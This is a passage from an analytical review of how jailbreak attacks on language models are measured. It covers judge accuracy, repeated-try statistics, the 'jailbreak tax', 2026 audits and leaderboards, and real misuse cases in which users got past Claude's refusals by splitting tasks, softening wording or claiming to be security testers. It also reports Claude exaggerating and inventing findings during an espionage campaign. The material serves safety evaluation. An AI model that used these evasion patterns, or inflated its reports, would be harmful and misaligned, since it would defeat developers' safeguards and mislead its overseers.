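Accuracy is a poor guide here. A judge that answered "no" every time would have been right 78% of the time, and one published method, which relies on the filter model Llama Guard, got exactly that score by finding no successes at all. Precision and recall say more, and together they give the size of the distortion:

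reported success rate / true success rate = recall / precision.

For the past-tense judge this is 0.75 / 0.40, or about 1.9, so it nearly doubled the success rate on this collection.

The test gives another reason to think the original 88% is too high, but it doesn't show by how much, so dividing it by 1.9 would be a mistake. Huang and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4, and the past tense was only one of the 11 jailbreaks that produced the answers. Their definition of success was also stricter than the one many papers use, so some of the "errors" are disagreements about what should count.

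StrongREJECT had the opposite problem in this test. It found only 26% of the real successes, although 69% of the successes it reported were real. Both studies can be right, because Souly and colleagues included many harmless answers, which StrongREJECT handles well, while Huang and colleagues removed the easy refusals and needed a yes-or-no verdict. Huang and colleagues blame the missed successes on abstract criteria that make the grader too cautious. When they used GPT-5.1 as the grader, StrongREJECT found none of the real successes, and they suggest that a more capable model applies a strict standard more strictly. That explanation doesn't quite fit StrongREJECT's instructions, which tell the grader to choose the higher score when in doubt.

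JailMeter breaks an answer into pieces and judges only those that bear on the original question. It was right 97% of the time, but the same researchers wrote the definition, labeled the answers and designed the judge. They also used 200 of the 330 answers to compare settings for the judge, though the setting made little difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the more capable GPT-4o inside JailMeter lowered its accuracy to 91%, so a judging method tested with one model needs to be retested with another.

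Automated judges can overstate or understate an attack's success rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared them with human votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would overstate the success rate by about 17%. Three general chat models had a precision of at least 0.81, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, so the worst of them missed nearly every successful jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers and found that many judges performed close to random guessing, depending on which model had written the answers. One likely reason is that attacks produce distorted text unlike anything in the judges' training data.

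In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues show how much this can matter when researchers rank attacks. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests, then scored the results with refusal keywords, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives average success rates over the three models for five of the attacks and for unchanged requests.

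| Attack | Refusal keywords | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| Nested stories | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Unchanged request | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation into rare languages ranked first among the eight attacks by two methods and last by the third. The first-place rankings are almost certainly misleading, because 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers sent to the classifier just translated the request back into English. Souly and colleagues had likewise found mostly vacuous or incoherent answers when they tried to reproduce a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4.

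The other disagreements are harder to settle, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual answers. The classifier may have missed harmful content in stories, or Qwen3 may have scored the answers too high. Qwen3's scores for persuasion call for particular caution, because Qwen3 also wrote the persuasive prompts. It gave Vicuna a perfect score on all 50 persuasion requests, including four for which every answer contained a stock refusal phrase.

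### What repeated tries add

The attempt budget has as large an effect as the judge. On GPT-4o, the first past-tense rewording worked on 57% of the requests. If every request had the same independent 57% chance on each try, the share that succeeded at least once in 20 tries would be

1 − 0.43²⁰ ≈ 0.99999995,

so all 100 requests would almost certainly succeed. Three tries would already be enough for 92%. The actual figure after 20 tries was 88%, which means that the requests differed a great deal and some of them resisted throughout.

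The correct formula averages over the requests. If request i has a chance pᵢ on each try, the expected success rate after K tries is

(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ].

For a given average chance of success per try, the more the requests differ in their chances, the fewer would be expected to succeed within 20 tries. At one extreme, 57 of the 100 requests would always succeed and 43 never would, so 20 tries would do no better than one. A less extreme mixture fits both observed figures. If 60% of the requests had a 91% chance on each try and the other 40% had a 6% chance, about 57% would succeed on the first try and about 88% within 20. Many other mixtures would also fit, but this one shows that a single headline rate can combine requests the model usually answers with others it nearly always refuses.

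The 12 requests that failed 20 times might have succeeded with more tries. A request with a 6% chance of success on each try has a 29% chance of failing 20 times in a row, but only a 0.2% chance of failing 100 times in a row. In the separate run with 100 tries, all 50 requests eventually succeeded, though they were a different set.

Repeated tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge wrongly reports success on a share f of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed tries is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. If f is 1%, this chance is 18% after 20 tries and 63% after 100. A 100% success rate after 100 tries is weaker evidence than it seems, and a judge that researchers have checked on single answers may not be reliable enough to pick the worst of 100.

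Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak, sending Llama-2 7B each of the 50 plain requests 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. On a single try, none had succeeded by any of the three scoring methods. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier, 50% by StrongREJECT's instructions and about 42% by an informal reading of the answers. So a fair test of a rewording should give the plain request the same number of tries, or compare only the first try of each.

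Changing the number of answers each attack is allowed can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and nested stories on 32%, but rewriting was allowed up to 25 answers per request and nested stories only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers, nested stories rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. They also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

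### Whether the new wording asks for the same thing

A success count can be misleading even when the judge makes no mistakes, because rewording a prompt may change the request. For example, a historian's question about how burglars opened a certain lock has a legitimate answer.

Rewording can also remove a request's harmful intent. *HarmTransform* (2025), which describes a method for disguising openly harmful requests, reports that some rewrites became so indirect that human annotators could not tell them from harmless text. The paper treats these as noise to discard. It also defines a preservation score, the share of rewrites that a judge model rates as keeping their harmful intent.

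An answer can also drift from the request without refusing it. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the disguised request was for a book promoting violence against a group of people. The model replied with generic advice on researching a topic, outlining chapters and editing a manuscript, which is related to the request but doesn't fulfill it.

Researchers disagree about how to handle these cases. *DARWIN* (2026) requires the reworded prompt to ask for the same action, aim at the same outcome, and keep any essential targets or constraints. A prompt fails if it only shares the original's topic, replaces a request for help with general discussion, or is ambiguous. Many past-tense questions would probably fail because they ask what other people did instead of asking for a plan.

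*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) gives instructions for judging the answer. Under these instructions, "narrative tense is not a reason" to discount an answer, because a report of past events or a third-person story can contain a working procedure. Alarming vocabulary, general names for the stages of an attack, and a promise to help do not count without concrete content. Help toward any harmful aim also counts, even if the user asked for something else.

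These rules can score the same answer to the lock question differently. Suppose the model gives the historian an exact account of each movement of the burglar's tools. The prompt probably fails *DARWIN*'s test of preserving the original intent, so the case would be excluded before anyone looked at the answer. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* would count the answer as harmful help. Huang and colleagues would count it only if it completely answered the original request, so they would reject an equally exact account of a different lock.

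A developer who wants to know what harmful information a model will provide should judge its answers. A researcher who claims that refusal training fails to generalize must also show that the reworded prompts kept their meaning. If rewording changed the question, a model that answers it has not failed to recognize the original request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion make this claim about generalization but check only the answers. Even if their judges correctly labeled many answers as harmful, those labels may not show that the model missed a harmful intent.

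### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, so a confident answer to the right question can score well even when it is wrong. Checking the facts would take expertise that most graders lack. To tell whether a jailbreak made an answer worse, a grader would also need to know what the model would have written without refusal training.

Souly and colleagues found early signs that jailbreaks make answers worse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Neither test should trigger refusals, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreaks themselves. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality the most.

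Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve things like counting bombs, which triggered the model's existing safety training. As a control, they rewrote the same problems about unicorns and other harmless, unusual subjects, and kept only those the model could solve in that form.

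The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

Accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions that the model answers, which keeps refusals from counting as mistakes. The share of all questions that an attacker gets answered correctly is then

success rate × normal accuracy × (1 − tax).

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school mathematics problems. PAIR's tax, the share of that accuracy lost, was about 91%, so the answers it got were right only about 8% of the time. Showing the model many examples of answered questions barely reduced its accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, with taxes of up to 26%. Across the attacks, the success rate and the tax were not clearly related.

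Some of PAIR's tax could be due to drift, since an attack that rewrites a mathematics problem may change the numbers or leave something out. But drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TAP, a related attack, also had one of the highest taxes even though Nikolić and colleagues had instructed it to leave the core of the question unchanged.

They also found that the tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as on the smaller versions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which tested 28 jailbreaks on five newer Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

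The mix of attacks probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and a model that cannot decode a question cannot answer it. In transcripts from three of the Claude models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play, reduced Haiku 4.5's performance considerably but reduced every stronger model's by less than 10%. The loss may therefore be small when a capable model is attacked in ordinary language. This is an extrapolation, because none of the 28 jailbreaks was a past-tense question, a poem or a word drawn in ASCII art.

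The tests used harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, as a stand-in for harmful tasks. This makes the answers easy to mark, but choosing the right option is easier than writing a correct procedure. Guessing also limits the measured tax. With four options, a model that normally gets 80% right would still get 25% by guessing, so its tax could hardly exceed 69%.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on harder tasks. The loss across all the models averaged 12.0% on the test that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary trial in which a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training had to carry out a longer task with tools, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is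 safe. Some attacks cause almost no loss, and an attacker can choose one of those.

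## Tests across the models of 2026

Most of the models in the experiments on tense, fiction and ASCII art are now out of date. In 2026, several groups ran much larger tests on newer models, but they grouped rewordings into broad families or combined them with other tricks. The two most detailed studies give no separate results for the past tense, verse or ASCII art, so they are better evidence about rewording in general than about any one of the older attacks.

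### An audit of three Anthropic models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests, and an uncensored open model wrote the tailored attacks.

In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrote each request once, using human persuasion strategies, and did not receive the reply. PAIR revised its prompt repeatedly in response to refusals. TAP, a tree search, tried several revisions at once for up to three rounds and dropped the weaker ones. The fourth kind of attack used six fixed templates that did not change with the request. They included encodings, a role-play and a request for an encyclopedia article.

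The table shows the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the test set) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

Persuasion and tree search made one attempt per request, so these figures are also shares of requests. The templates made six attempts per request. If each of their successes was on a different request, the 80 against Opus 4.8 covered about 1% of requests and the 17 against Fable 5 about 0.2%. Both shares are still lower than persuasion's, but on Fable 5 the gap would be 17 requests against 33, much narrower than the gap between the percentages in the table.

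An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The judges came from five companies, none of them Anthropic. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% of these answers harmful, while the other four rated 58% to 67% harmful, so an answer usually needed a harmful rating from all four to count.

The ranking depends partly on how strict this rule is. With persuasion and tree search pooled, Fable 5.1 did worst, at 8.2%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 5.8% and Fable 5 at 2.7%. If one vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have done slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 did best under every rule. The judges saw only answers that a first automated scorer had flagged, so they could not catch any successes it missed. Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale.

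The audit also has no results for the plain requests. Its list includes subjects such as medical and legal advice, where a model might have answered some requests without any rewording. The rates therefore show how often an attack ended in a harmful answer, but not how much the attack contributed.

### The rise in persuasion on Fable 5.1

Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, but Franco used a newer Qwen model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. Part of the rise may therefore come from better prompts rather than from weaker resistance in Fable 5.1.

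Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped persuasion and tree search about equally, but that the gap in tree search is "exactly zero" once unanswered prompts are left out. In the audit's own figures, however, tree search succeeded among answered prompts 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a gap of 2.4 percentage points.

The argument also has a more basic weakness, which is that a better attacker could easily make more difference to one-shot persuasion than to tree search. Tree search lets a poor attacker use the replies to improve its prompt over several drafts, while one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the first draft. Franco also points out that Fable 5.1 resisted tree search better than Fable 5 in one category of harm, which a stronger attacker cannot explain. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is easier to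 persuade. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

Unanswered prompts also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 24% and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Among the prompts that each model answered, tree search worked about equally well on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search to the unanswered prompts. The success rate of persuasion still differed widely, at 0.7% on Fable 5, 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

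An empty reply still protects against an attacker, so the rates for all attempts are the better measure of security. But a model that often gives empty replies to attackers may also give them to honest users, and the audit included no harmless requests to test this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new index that scores models on harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects, so a model cannot come first by refusing everything.

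### Changed context or tailored wording

Franco concludes that the remaining weakness is "contextual, not lexical", meaning that attacks now work by changing the setting of a request rather than disguising its words. The failure of the encodings fits this, but the role-play and the encyclopedia article also failed, even though they change the setting. Even if the role-play had produced all 80 of the template successes against Opus 4.8, it would have worked on only 1% of requests, a third of the rate for persuasion.

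The results better fit a distinction between fixed templates and wording tailored to each request. Developers can train on a well-known template, and a single filter can recognize it around any request. An attacking model writes a new justification for each request, which leaves less of a pattern to learn.

The timing of the successes also suggests that tailoring matters. About half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models worked in the first round, apparently before the attacker had seen any reply. Much of the apparent benefit of adapting may therefore come from a well-chosen first draft. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

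Tailoring cannot be the whole explanation, and the choice of approach evidently matters too. On Fable 5, the first round of tree search succeeded on roughly 2.6% of requests and one-shot persuasion on 0.4%, although the attacker tailored both and had no feedback in either. Tree search could try three drafts in that round, but three tries at the persuasion rate would succeed on only about 1.3% of requests.

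Franco would also have needed to test encodings tailored to each request to separate the effect of context from that of tailoring. ArtPrompt is one such encoding, because it draws only the most alarming word in a request as ASCII art. The audit did not include it, so the failure of whole-text encodings is weak evidence about ASCII art.

Vocabulary may also matter more than "not lexical" implies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that models that had seemed reasonably safe, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, became unsafe once the usual warning cues were removed from the test requests. Used as an attack, this rewriting succeeded 90% to 98% of the time. Persuasive rewrites often soften the vocabulary too, and Franco's results cannot separate the effect of persuasion from that of vocabulary. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) is closer to Franco's view. It found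 that defenses were strongest against the literal content of the input and weaker against prompts that manipulate the apparent intent, although techniques aimed at the output also got through.

### Universal jailbreaks at four companies

All three models in the audit come from Anthropic. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as single attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. They used 72 requests in each of five domains, covering chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

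The researchers built the attacks from 67 known techniques, including stories, role-play, claims of authority and encodings. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per domain, tested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran only those that passed both rounds on the full set.

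| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

About 1 in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, as were more than three quarters of the expert's combinations. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost.

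These attacks were all static, and although some sent a follow-up message, its text did not depend on the model's reply. Static attacks therefore still work very well on some leading models, which one could not have predicted from Franco's results. However, the successful attacks usually combined several techniques, and the published totals do not show how well a story or a claim of authority would have worked alone.

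FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard, under which none of these known attacks, or easily found versions of them, should reliably get practical help in the five domains. The standard requires only defenses that other developers already use, so a model that fails it could be made more secure with existing methods. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### What it means to find none

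The 1,000 random attacks were a tiny sample of the possible combinations. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks for a model, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so finding none is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 300,000 working attacks out of 100 million. The expert's 500 failures make such a high rate less likely for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they cannot simply be added to the calculation because the expert did not choose those attacks at random.

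The 75% threshold would also exclude an attack that got harmful answers to 60% of the requests in every domain, although many attackers need only one good answer. The automated evaluators also tended to undercount jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 answers labeled by humans, they missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2% of the failed attempts. An attack that worked on slightly more than 75% of requests could therefore easily have scored below the threshold.

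Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target model's replies. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models and plan to include them in later versions. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result for the two models with no universal jailbreaks "is not a certificate of safety."

Fable 5's recent history supports that warning. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model on June 12, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic dealt with the problem and made the model available again on July 1. FAR.AI's clean result comes from tests in the week of July 13, soon after Anthropic had repaired this serious weakness, which someone else had found.

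Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* is about testing models with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. He reports that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it tested, although they had become much harder to find. The talk discusses GPT-5, so it predates the models in FAR.AI's comparison, but it shows how much skilled people can find when they have time to revise their attacks.

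In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that all four products' safeguards reacted to the prompts by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The testers got around the safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan from each product in less than 12 hours.

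The GAO test is closer than either of the larger studies to what a determined person would do, but it cannot give a success rate. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment once per product and did not disclose which product gave which result. All four companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

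### How the two large studies fit together

Franco's audit and FAR.AI's comparison both tested Fable 5, but they measured different things. Franco's attacker used tree search, which could write a different prompt for every request, and got harmful answers to 5% of requests. In FAR.AI's comparison, Timm and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack that worked on at least 54 of 72 requests, and found none. The results are compatible because a model could fail on 5% of requests with tailored prompts and still be far from failing FAR.AI's test.

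The subjects differ too. Franco's ten categories of harm range from insults and copyright to child safety, while FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put the most work into safeguards, including filters outside the model. Timm and colleagues tested the companies' own services with whatever filters were in place. Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway and cautions that the audit does not represent the full set of production safeguards, which would lower the rates further.

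The two studies also use the word "static" differently. Timm and colleagues still call a prompt static if a model rewrites it once without seeing the target's reply. By that definition, Franco's persuasion attack is also static, although the audit contrasts it with the static templates. Franco's claim that static attacks no longer work covers only the six templates.

In both studies, a fixed attack seldom worked across many requests on Anthropic's models. Franco also suggests that obfuscation alone is no longer viable against leading models in general. An audit of one company's models cannot support that claim, and FAR.AI's results cast doubt on it, because combinations of fixed techniques often worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

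### Differences between developers

Some models often comply with dangerous requests even without an added jailbreak. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents in a sealed-off environment. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that the models complied in about 15% of runs. The lowest rate for any model was 3.6% and the highest was 44.2%. When Arena ran each request five times, an average of 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once. Arena did not reword the requests, though some of the original users may already have disguised what they wanted.

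Some old templates also still work. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in every domain tested. One of the successful attacks was a public jailbreak written for the model's previous version and used unchanged.

Closed models vary almost as much. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 of them. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, and attacks over several turns succeeded 8% to 88% of the time. Low success rates on single prompts did not always hold over several turns. They rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, while Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks over several turns better than single prompts. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that doesn't explain such a wide spread between models.

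In the same test, one setting could matter as much as the choice of developer. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of conversational attacks by 45 percentage points. A company that builds a product on such a model may turn reasoning off to save money, and its users would have no way of knowing.

### Changes from one version to the next

Newer versions are often harder to jailbreak, but not always. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or of the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 under random search, although it had improved in one domain. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 may also show a newer model doing worse, unless the change of attacker explains them.

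A model line with weak security can apparently improve quickly. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, scores models on security, with higher scores being better. Its *adversarial tales* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16 in July, the lowest among the leading models. Its later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93. That entry is for a version labeled "High", probably a reasoning setting, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning rather than better safety training.

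OpenAI's system card reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests models and runs public jailbreaking contests, measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards in two tests about weapons, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, the rates were between 1.4% and 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 6% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks include single prompts and conversations, so the figures do not measure rewording alone.

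Rates this low can still be a problem when attackers persist. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people would have succeeded within 100 messages. Successes must therefore have been concentrated among people who were more skilled, sent far more messages or chose easier models.

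## Records of real use

The people in the tests described so far were researchers, testers or contestants. Evidence about people who try jailbreaks for their own purposes comes from prompts they share online, companies' investigations of misuse, and court filings. These records cover only a small and unusual part of what people try.

### Jailbreak prompts shared online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by using labels that users had given them. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept revising and reposting theirs for more than 100 days.

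The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by how much text they shared. Most of the 131 groups were small and lasted an average of 42 days. The 11 groups with at least nine prompts lasted an average of 208 days and spread across about seven sources each.

The earliest and most widespread of these groups contained DAN, the character without rules, and its close variants. Prompts in other groups told the model that it was running in a special developer mode, called the conversation an exception to its usual ethics, set up a fictional world or asked for answers in a narrative style. Many prompts combined several of these approaches. Most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-playing games, so a filter that blocked similar prompts would probably block many players too.

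None of the 11 larger groups was based on ASCII art. This is weak evidence that people weren't interested in it, because the collection ended before the ArtPrompt paper came out in 2024. The grouping method also favors templates that people can copy and reuse with any request, so it is less likely to pick up single questions reworded in the past tense.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) included a user study in which 92 participants of varied expertise wrote their own jailbreak prompts. People who write jailbreaks for a study may not behave like those who want the answer.

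### How the shared prompts stopped working

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 larger groups, using 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibited. The table shows how often three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 gave answers that addressed the question.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | 69% | 100% |
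| June | 41% | 67% | 100% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The rates for plain questions are high because the forbidden subjects included political lobbying and legal advice, which GPT-3.5 usually discussed anyway. The jailbreaks raised the March rate from 5% to 52% for illegal activity but lowered it from 97% to 90% for lobbying, partly because the model sometimes stayed in character and declined tasks that did not suit the role. So when someone reports online that a jailbreak worked, the plain question might have worked too.

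By November, the average jailbreak did much worse than asking the question directly. The new version even refused to add one and one when the question came inside some of the old prompts, so it was evidently responding to the familiar prompts rather than to harm in the questions. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

Small wording changes brought the average back up to between 27% and 39%, and one kind of change raised the rate for the most effective prompt to 86%. These rates are only of historical interest, but the 2026 audit of Anthropic's models found a similar pattern, in which well-known templates mostly failed and newly written prompts did better.

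### Intruders who claimed to be testing security

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

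The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but it is more like the false claim to be a locksmith than a nested story, because the operators presented the situation as real. Such a claim is hard to judge because genuine testers use many of the same tools and methods as intruders. The main difference is whether they have permission, which a model usually can't verify from a conversation.

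The case doesn't show how much the claim contributed. The operators also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude might have done many of these without being given any reason. Anthropic's account includes no count of refusals and no comparison with plain requests.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. These errors look a little like the jailbreak tax, but Anthropic does not link them to the false claim, and models make similar mistakes in legitimate work.

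A stated purpose worked less well in another case. Claims Journal (2026) reports that an intruder used Claude against Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025. The security company Gambit found the conversations online. The intruder said the work was for a bug bounty, a reward organizations offer for finding flaws in their systems. Claude questioned this claim when the instructions included deleting logs, replying that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions."

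A model that treats a stated purpose as evidence should behave this way, because the rest of the request contradicted the claim. The intruder then stopped discussing the matter and gave Claude a detailed plan to follow. This got past Claude's safeguards despite its earlier suspicion, although Anthropic says Claude still refused some requests during the attack.

Parts of this account are disputed. Gambit says the intruder also got help from ChatGPT, while OpenAI says its tools refused. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach. Gambit published its findings as it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to want attention.

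### What users did after a refusal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, Claude objected and the user tried again in a different way.

| Operation | Claude's objection | What the user did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio output in the Central African Republic | Flagged political criteria in a system for scoring staff | Gave the criteria neutral names | The scoring continued |
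| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Refused several requests, at one point identifying a document as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording | Work toward the same capability continued |
| Surveillance by Chinese security bodies | Refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest | Prompted again | Claude wrote guidance naming ten private citizens as targets |
| Malware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians | Refused nine of ten openly malicious direct requests | Split the work into harmless-looking tasks | The safeguards worked less consistently |

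The first two cases resemble the experiments in which softer wording reduced refusals. They show that some users discover this themselves, using the model's objection to work out which words to change. In the Chinese case, Anthropic does not explain how the second prompt differed from the first, so simply trying again may have been enough.

Of the four cases, only the Iranian one has a refusal rate, and that rate covers only the direct requests. There is no matching figure for the divided tasks, so we can't tell how much dividing them helped.

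Some users left out their purpose instead of inventing one. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The persuasion experiments don't cover this approach.

Users also gave Claude roles that hid very little about the task. In one Chinese operation, the user told it to act as a senior public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government, which openly described the work the user wanted. A role in a prompt is therefore not always a jailbreak, even when the task breaks the developer's rules.

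Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical misuse. It was also investigating its own product. It admits several failures, but outsiders cannot check the conversations for failures it did not report.

### Fiction in a lawsuit against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* that he got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his requests as fiction, and that the answers contributed to his death.

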